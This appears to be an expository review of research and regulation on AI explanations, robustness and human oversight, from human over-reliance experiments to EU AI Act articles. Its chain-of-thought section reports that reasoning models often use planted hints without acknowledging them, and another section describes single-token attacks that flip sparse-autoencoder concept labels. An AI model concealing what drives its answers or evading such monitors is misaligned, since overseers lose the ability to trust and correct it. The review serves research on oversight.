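An explanation can raise accuracy in most trials and still fail to protect anyone from errors. Suppose the decision is yes or no, and the model is right in a share a of cases. A person accepts a share p of its right answers and a share q of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so

accuracy of person with model = a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − q)

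Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive, so that people accept 10 percentage points more of the model's answers, right and wrong alike. If the model is 90 percent accurate, the additional right answers add 9 points to the person's accuracy and the wrong ones subtract 1, a gain of 8. At a new hospital where the model is 55 percent accurate, the same explanation adds 1 point. If the model's accuracy drops to 40 percent, the explanation lowers the person's accuracy by 2 points.

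A persuasive explanation can therefore look useful in a trial on familiar data and become useless or harmful after a distribution shift. A trial that gives only correct advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations but acknowledges that it tested only correct advice. To show that explanations support oversight, researchers must measure p and q separately.

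### People and models on unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, measured both, on familiar and shifted data. They reasoned that most experiments favour the model because the test cases resemble its training data, and that people might contribute more on new kinds of cases.

They set three tasks, each with 1,296 online workers. In two of them, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years (the COMPAS data). In the third, they identified a person's profession from a short biography. The crime models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were the shifted cases. The profession model was trained on longer biographies and was also tested on short ones. The table gives the accuracy of people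 and models working separately.

| Task | Familiar cases: people, model | Shifted cases: people, model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9%, 68.4% | 55.9%, 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0%, 65.5% | 54.5%, 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5%, 84.1% | 68.4%, 76.6% |

On each task, one group worked without help. The other five first trained on examples with explanations, and three of these also saw the model's predictions and explanations while deciding. Static explanations coloured the important features or words. Interactive ones also let participants change the input, such as by changing a defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

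On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone on all three tasks. On shifted cases, the gap narrowed in 17 of 18 comparisons. For the two crime tasks it nearly disappeared, and some groups scored slightly higher than the model, though never significantly. This was mostly because the models had become much worse, and matching a model that is 55 percent accurate is only slightly better than guessing, which gives 50 percent.

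Liu and colleagues use "overtrust" for agreement with wrong predictions, which is q in the formula. On the pretrial task, overtrust was lower for younger defendants than for older ones, even in the group that never saw a prediction. They take the lower overtrust as a sign that people may be better at recognising the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. But the people who saw no predictions can't have been recognising mistakes, so at least part of the effect must be that their own judgements coincided with the model's errors less often.

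Seeing the predictions and explanations generally increased overtrust. On the profession task, accuracy rose anyway, because the model was right about three times in four even on short biographies. On the crime tasks, no form of help significantly changed accuracy. The formula predicts roughly this pattern when people become more willing to agree with everything. Since no group saw predictions without explanations, the experiment can't show which of the two had this effect.

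Interactive explanations did no better than static ones at improving accuracy or reducing overtrust, although people found them more useful on the crime tasks. Participants who used them were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their pretrial decisions, and race and sex as important in the COMPAS task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the interactive tool reinforced existing biases. The participants weren't judges, and judges might have used the explanations differently.

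Oversight also requires people and models to make different mistakes, because an explanation can't do much to help a supervisor who would have made the same mistake alone. Hildt notes that the Copenhagen dispatchers and the model missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer of them.

### When the model's arithmetic is visible

Heat maps are vague, so Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models help people catch errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight features, and the weights of the features were either shown or hidden. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences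 between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, far too much for such a small home. Anyone who could see the weights had enough information to work this out.

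In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though adopting its predictions would have made them more accurate on average. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth gave the same results.

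Participants' price estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were compared with its actual sale price. People who saw the model's weights gave estimates further from that price than people who used the model without seeing them, and people with no model came closest. The displayed weights were exactly those the model used, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the reason. However, the participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and the main result on errors comes from one unusual example. It shows that transparency can make a mistake harder to notice, but a doctor who knows what a weight should be might do better.

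### Why people accept wrong answers

One proposed mechanism is that people take an explanation, whatever its content, as a sign that the model is competent. The increases in trust that Din and colleagues found fit this account, as does the study in which explanations raised confidence in wrong predictions. But the experiments on apartment prices give it little support. In the first, people reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, but the difference didn't recur in the second experiment and didn't affect how closely people followed the model. In Jabbour's experiment, accuracy with the biased models was no worse with heat maps than without, so the maps don't seem to have caused the over-reliance.

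Information overload is a better explanation of the apartment results. People who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's answers and at estimating ordinary prices. Working through the numbers may have kept them from noticing that the apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar limit among 1,000 participants, who became less accurate at working out a model's answer as it required more operations. In a study of 28 clinicians that Din and colleagues review, more detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions were harder to understand and made diagnosis less accurate.

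Some explanations can't be checked against the case. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, a participant asked why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would follow the terms of release. The researchers suggest that people may restrain themselves after a serious charge, but the participant couldn't tell whether the pattern was real. Rejecting every prediction that came with a surprising reason would mean rejecting some correct ones. By contrast, if a model calls someone a surgeon because of the word "surgery", a reader can check in the sentence whether the word supports the answer.

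A clinician can see that a heat map over the bones lies outside the lungs, but she can't tell whether the model relied on the bones or the map is misleading. Heat maps in Adebayo's experiments highlighted hospital tags even when the network ignored them, so a clinician who has seen many such maps may have good reason to discount an odd one. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians may not realise they have misunderstood. In another study in Din's review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs.

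People can over-rely on a model even when it comes with no explanation. In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants with a model overestimated the prices of both unusual apartments compared with those who had none, even when the model's weights were hidden. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which people start from the number they are given and adjust it too little. Anchoring could also account for much of the harm in Jabbour's experiment, since the harm occurred with and without heat maps.

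### What helped

If anchoring is part of the problem, people should do better when they form their own opinion first. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The early estimates may not be the only reason, because the training was also shorter and the unusual apartments no longer always came last.

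The fourth experiment tested a simpler remedy, a note telling some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of features. With this note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Seeing them still gave no advantage, so the benefit came from the warning rather than the transparency.

In Din's review, the two studies that reduced reliance on wrong predictions were both designed to do so. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes advice harder to accept without thought. That study also used explanations based on similar examples, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. The other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments for the clinician to weigh.

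Din and colleagues also found more promising results for explanations based on examples or medical concepts than for attributions. This may be because clinicians can compare an earlier case with the present one, or look for a named finding in the scan. The comparison is tentative because the studies used different tasks, models and clinicians. In one study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians at six hospitals rated explanations that outlined structures in ultrasound images as useful in 72.4 percent of cases, but these ratings don't show that anyone caught an error.

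An alternative is to tell people how sure the model is. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which stated confidence helped people decide when to agree with a prediction. Clinicians have rarely tried this with explanations of medical images, since only two of the 51 studies in Din's review used explanations based on uncertainty. Stated confidence is short, so it is unlikely to overload anyone. But it comes from the same model as the prediction, and a shortcut can distort both. For example, DeGrave's letter swap sharply raised the network's reported probability of COVID-19.

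Software can warn users that a case is unlike the training data without relying on the model's confidence. In Liu's crime tasks, it could have flagged every shifted case by checking the defendant's age. Such a warning would give the user a reason to be careful but not the right answer, and it would work only for differences that somebody had thought to measure.

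## Does the link hold for large language models?

Most of the evidence that robustness and explainability support each other comes from image classifiers. Researchers know much less about this link in large language models. One theory is that networks are both hard to explain and vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they pack many features into a small space, but its main tests have used toy models and image networks, and their results conflict.

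Attacks on text also differ from attacks on images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace, add or remove whole tokens. A limit on the number of edits, or a requirement that the text keep its meaning, therefore replaces the limit ε. An edit can meet the first condition and fail the second. Deleting one word turns "no sign of pneumonia" into "sign of pneumonia", and a model that changes its answer in response is working properly.

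### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these steps can affect the answer, because the model generates the answer from both the question and the steps. But the steps may leave out the factors that determined the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its reasoning steps by altering them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

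Another test plants a hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this version:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again, but first tell the model that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, C. They choose the letter at random from the options the model didn't pick.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
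4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Because the letter is random, a model that switches its answer shows a lack of robustness, and a faithful explanation would mention what caused the switch. Researchers at Anthropic ran tests of this kind on reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* cites a study with more favourable results, in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length. That study used only hints that appeal to someone's opinion, on a single set of exam questions, and all three models are now old.

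The score is also hard to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the idea that reasoning must mention a hint to be faithful. A model can also mention the professor in passing without being influenced, and a search for the word "professor" would wrongly count that as an admission.

Robustness also affects the score. Suppose one model switches its answer on 40 of 200 questions and admits using the hint on 12 of them, a rate of 30 percent. A more robust model that switches on just two questions can score only 0, 50 or 100 percent, which is weak evidence of how faithful its reasoning usually is, and a model that never switches has no score.

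Written reasoning may make a model more robust even if it isn't a faithful explanation. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that letting reasoning models think longer made them more resistant to some attacks. The extra computation could have caused this, so the result doesn't show that a supervisor can rely on what the model writes. According to research cited in *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and the problem varies sharply between model families.

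### A possible common cause

Other researchers look for explanations inside the network. They assume that a layer represents each feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of its activations. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength, the layer's activation vector h is roughly the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all features.

A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than that, so some of the directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of Llama 3 8B, which has to choose among more than 128,000 possible tokens using 4,096 dimensions. The overlap distorts what the network reads for each feature:

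reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

This works on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If two of them are active at a strength of 0.1, they add only 0.02 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 50 at that strength adds 0.5, which may be enough to change the answer.

Superposition would also make a network hard to read, because a single neuron would help represent many unrelated features. Reducing the overlap might therefore improve both robustness and interpretability. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability, after finding that as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack. The paper was tentative about how much this explained adversarial examples in practice.

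### Evidence for the hypothesis

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network can store more features when they are rarely active, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. More superposition generally made the network easier to attack. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much average overlap between features as robust ones.

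However, vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and some robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. This suggests that both the number of features and their arrangement matter.

Nobody can list the true features of a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few entries dᵢ from a large learned dictionary. A common version minimises

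‖h − Σ zᵢ dᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many entries, whose strengths are the zᵢ. On ResNet18, an image network, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately with the same number of active entries. PGD attacks raised the average number of active entries in the last layer from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks activate many overlapping features at once.

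Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. One possible cause is that robust networks ignore fine detail and have more regular activations, which would be easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. They had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

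Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition in a simpler case, an artificial task in which a network receives evidence for several classes and picks the class with the most. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as they added classes. The attacks that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

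They then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, and put a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that disguised a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". When ten classes shared two dimensions, the overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. Superposition among the classes is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it isn't the only possible cause, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge.

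A network can develop this weakness without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, until six dimensions instead of 29 accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Why adversarial training might reduce overlap

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop features that an attacker can easily disturb, so it has fewer features to represent. He tested this with 100 artificial features, multiplying 30 by 6 and 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried. Ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels.

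The mechanism resembles the linear example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which robust training kept one strong feature and discarded many weak ones. But the experiment's settings made the result very likely. An attacker could change the input by roughly five to eight times the size of a typical weak feature, and each weak feature contributed so little to the input that ignoring it barely increased the reconstruction error. In a real network, weak features may together carry a lot of useful information. Elimadi leaves open whether having fewer features makes a real network easier to interpret.

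### Evidence against a simple link

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase superposition while making a network more robust. They train a sparse autoencoder and calculate the share pᵢ of its total activity that goes to each entry. The number of "effective features" is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 if four entries are equally active, but only about 1.2 if one entry accounts for 97 percent of the activity and the other three for 1 percent each. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so a layer of two neurons would score 2 in the first case and about 0.6 in the second.

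One study used PGD to train networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The number of effective features rose to as much as double on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60 percent on tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many.

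Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features as a defence, while one short of capacity has to drop some. That could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet instead of the ten in CIFAR-10. The two teams also measured superposition differently. F measures how widely activity is spread over features but ignores the angles between them, so a network could gain features and still arrange them in a way that makes it harder to attack.

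Bereska and colleagues call their findings preliminary and didn't measure whether the networks became easier to interpret. If networks with more effective features also proved easier to interpret, reduced superposition couldn't be the general reason robust image models have clearer gradients.

The hypothesis remains plausible for language models, but the experiments don't test it on them. Bereska and colleagues measured superposition in Pythia-70M, a small language model, but didn't examine the model's robustness. A convincing test would reduce superposition in a language model and check whether the model became harder to attack and its features easier to identify.

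### Do feature labels survive small changes?

Sparse autoencoders are another way to explain language models. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary and give the entry a label, such as "legal language". If the labels are reliable, a supervisor could read the labels of the active entries to see what the model is representing.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Their attack changes a single token. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements, tries them, and keeps the one that most changes the active entries in the desired way. One version pushed the entries away from the original set and left only about 20 to 30 percent of them the same. Another nearly doubled the overlap with the entries for an unrelated text. The attacks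 could also switch most of the individual entries they targeted on or off, except those that hardly responded to anything.

As with a changed heat map, the new labels might be correct, because the model's own representation might have changed. To check, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the rate at which these classifiers missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. The model had mostly preserved the broad meaning, although these classifiers wouldn't detect changes in finer details.

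Harmless edits also affected the labels. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, only 66 to 73 percent of the active entries stayed the same. However, synonyms never switched off the individual entries that Li and colleagues had selected as the most active, so much of the loss probably came from weaker entries, which count as much as strong ones in the overlap score. The texts were also short, mostly 5 to 30 tokens, so one word made up a larger share of them than it would of a patient's full medical notes.

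The autoencoder's design may cause some of this instability. A TopK autoencoder, the type used with Llama 3, keeps only the k highest-scoring entries, so a tiny change can replace one label with another when two scores near the cutoff are almost equal. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) investigates whether scores close to the cutoff can predict which entries will fail when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and whether this suggests a repair. An interface could also show the scores, so that a supervisor would know which labels scored just above the cutoff.

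Labels can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same model from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable entries, which reappear after retraining, with unstable ones, which don't. Stable entries were about 4.5 times as likely to have a description that perfectly predicted when they would be active. They also more often described phrases, while unstable entries more often responded to word fragments. Stability and interpretability are linked here, but a stable entry may still be easy for an attacker to switch off.

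### An older warning from text classifiers

Before large language models became common, researchers often explained text classifiers with attributions for each word. They judged faithfulness with a version of the deletion test, masking the highest-scoring words one at a time until the classifier changed its answer. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, define the resulting score as

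fidelity = 1 − average share of tokens masked before the answer changes

If the answer changes after three of ten words, that text scores 0.7. If it never changes, the text gets the lowest possible score.

The measure can compare two explanations of the same classifier, but Crothers and colleagues showed that using it to compare different classifiers is misleading. They applied the same attribution method, integrated gradients, to BERT and RoBERTa, two related language models adapted to classify text. Each pair of figures in the table lists BERT first, and all figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

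| Texts | Accuracy (F1 score) | Fidelity | Answer never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0, 92.0 | 49.1, 45.5 | 35.0, 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | 90.3, 90.7 | 30.4, 11.8 | 9.0, 86.0 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6, 83.0 | 10.3, 5.0 | 88.0, 94.0 |
| Climate tweets | 65.0, 74.6 | 67.8, 72.2 | 5.5, 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate at detecting abuse, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91 percent of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment seldom makes it abusive. RoBERTa was therefore usually right to keep its answer, but this robustness lowered its fidelity score. Masked texts, like blanked-out images, also differ from the training data, and classifiers vary in how they respond to them. An earlier study had used such scores to suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

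Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose testing faithfulness with adversarial examples instead of masking. They change a few words or characters until the classifier's answer flips, then compare the explanation's word rankings before and after. They argue that a different answer must have different reasons, so a faithful explanation should change too. Their distance between the rankings is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they are reversed.

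Manna and Sett call this a necessary but not sufficient test of faithfulness, and random scores would indeed do fairly well on it, with an average distance of about 0.5. The test may not be necessary either, because a classifier's answer can flip without any change in how the words rank. Suppose a classifier adds up the contributions of three words, 2.0, 1.0 and −2.9, and answers "positive" because the total is 0.1. If a synonym lowers the first contribution to 1.8, the total becomes −0.1 and the answer flips, but the ranking stays the same. Manna and Sett reduce this problem by keeping only adversarial examples on which the classifier is at least 70 percent confident of its new answer.

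## What do laws and standards require?

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems in many high-stakes settings to be robust and reasonably transparent. It links the two properties in a few places, but none of its main provisions explicitly requires an explanation to stay accurate when someone manipulates the input or the population changes. American rules are looser, and in one case a good enough explanation can exempt medical software from review.

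Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are defined through two annexes. Annex III lists uses, including credit scoring and several kinds of policing, and Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. A lender's credit model therefore falls under Annex III, while a hospital's X-ray classifier normally falls under Annex I. The Act calls the company that makes a system the provider, and the lender or hospital that uses it the deployer.

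| Article | Main duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Transparent operation and instructions for use | Provider | December 2027 (Annex III), August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system | Provider | Same dates |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Same dates |
| 86 | Explanation of an individual decision | Deployer | August 2026 |

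### Robustness in the instructions for use

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. For example, a provider that knows its X-ray classifier performs worse with a different scanner must tell the hospital. This is the Act's clearest link between explainability and robustness, because providers must disclose how robust a system is as part of their duty of transparency.

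The duty to explain outputs is weaker. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks this ability seems to have nothing to describe. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques for meeting several parts of Article 13. But Article 13 doesn't prescribe any technique, and for some systems a plain account of what a score means might be enough.

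### Oversight when robustness fails

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

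*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points to a clause under which human oversight should reduce risks, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include robustness. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch problems that the engineers missed, but experiments such as Jabbour's suggest that clinicians given heat maps often fail to catch them.

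The word "correctly" in Article 14 comes closest to requiring robust explanations. If an attack made a heat map misleading, a radiologist who trusted the map would misinterpret the system's output. The text would support a regulator who argued that the system breaches the article. It would also support a provider who replied that the duty takes account of the interpretation tools "available", and that no available heat map withstands every attack.

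The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. A deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have verified it separately. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Which attacks the Act covers

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It uses these terms differently from most researchers. "Robustness" covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which could include a new scanner or older patients. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity, and providers must take measures against them "where appropriate". The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article itself sets no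 maximum perturbation size ε and no minimum accuracy under attack.

Article 15 doesn't mention explanations, so it is unclear whether it covers an attack that changes only the heat map. It requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance", and a heat map on a doctor's screen is arguably an output. But the article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, and the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues left the predicted label unchanged. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance, which fits an attack on the diagnosis better than an attack on its explanation.

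The protection is also limited to attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it wouldn't cover a company that builds its own model to deceive LIME and SHAP, as in Slack and colleagues' scenario. Article 13 might cover this case, since it requires the instructions for use to be correct.

Article 15 may discourage detailed explanations. Its list of threats includes attacks on confidentiality, and explanations can help outsiders copy a model or find out whose records it was trained on. A provider could cite this risk as a reason to tell deployers less.

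### The right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. It lets people contest fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, ask for a person to review those decisions, and obtain information about the logic involved. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, and scholars disagreed about whether a binding right existed.

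The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

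The words "actually applied" are close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. American lending rules similarly require the reasons for a refusal to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that reported a decoy feature in place of race would break both rules. But accurate reasons can still differ sharply between similar applicants, and a statement about what would have changed a past decision doesn't bind the lender after it retrains its model.

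Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to decisions people make based on an AI system's output. The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A patient whose doctor relied on an X-ray classifier would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that such limits may make the right matter less than its GDPR equivalent.

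BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the article. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. An unfaithful explanation would fail this test because it would lead people to challenge the wrong reason. The legal standard, "clear and meaningful", is vaguer, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation might seem to meet it.

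### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were originally due from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities. The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates.

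Companies that follow an official harmonised standard can presume that they comply with the requirements it covers, so these standards will largely determine what "appropriate" robustness means. A guide written before the Omnibus passed by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still under development. A separate part, prEN 18229-1, covers transparency and human oversight, and another standard, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity. Because the topics are split this way, all three documents could easily omit a test of whether explanations withstand attacks.

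Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian consumer manual, gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus left that date unchanged. The right may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption leaves a serious gap for distribution shift, because a model can get worse while its design stays the same. If a private clinic bought an X-ray classifier in 2027 and its patient population changed over the next five years, Articles 13 to 15 still wouldn't apply to the classifier, but medical device law would.

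### Did the EU declare these the most important properties?

As part of his case for requiring both properties, Holzinger wrote in 2021 that the European Union had declared robustness and explainability "definitely the most important properties" for trustworthy AI. His source is *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a technical report from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

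The report doesn't support such a strong claim. It carries a notice that it implies no policy position of the Commission. Hamon and colleagues describe explainability and robustness as "key elements for a future regulation" and their wider topics as of prime importance, but they add that these topics cover only some aspects of trustworthy AI. They also give an unranked list of the seven requirements of the Commission's expert group, where robustness shares an entry with safety, and explainability is one part of transparency. The other five are human oversight, privacy, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

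The report does support Holzinger's view that the two properties belong together. Hamon and colleagues call them "largely intertwined" because engineers commonly make a system reliable by understanding how it works. They also argue that human review of automated decisions can be effective only if the reviewer understands the processing. Their recommendations nevertheless treat the two properties separately. They propose standard methods for assessing robustness, and "explainability-by-design" for systems that may harm people's fundamental rights. They also recommend impact assessments and shared guidance on known vulnerabilities.

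### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It covers robustness under "valid and reliable", adversarial examples under "secure and resilient", and explanations under "explainable and interpretable".

NIST warns that treating the characteristics one at a time won't make a system trustworthy, because they usually involve trade-offs, such as between interpretability and privacy or between predictive accuracy and interpretability. The AI Act's main articles contain no comparable warning. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to balance the characteristics. Its framework also recommends documenting how far a system's performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed, and explaining and validating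 the model. An organisation could do all of this without testing the explanations on shifted data.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Those changes wouldn't affect the framework's recommendations on robustness or explanations.

### Medical devices

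The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires software to be designed to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use. It has no specific rule on explaining an AI system's individual outputs. Holzinger's 2021 statement that regulation had already made explainability mandatory in fields such as medicine was therefore too strong. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk devices in August 2028, but the Omnibus lets the Commission limit them where device law already gives equivalent protection.

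In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for tests under clinically relevant conditions and for monitoring after release. They also recommend assessing how well the clinician and the model perform together, including whether people can interpret the output. The principles come closer to a joint assessment of explainability and robustness than the AI Act's main articles do, but they aren't binding.

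American law sometimes allows explanation to replace regulatory review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and needn't rely primarily on those recommendations. Such software doesn't go through the FDA's device review or any robustness tests that review would involve. The exemption relies on professionals to catch errors when they see the reasons. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier would not qualify.

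### What a compliant provider could leave untested

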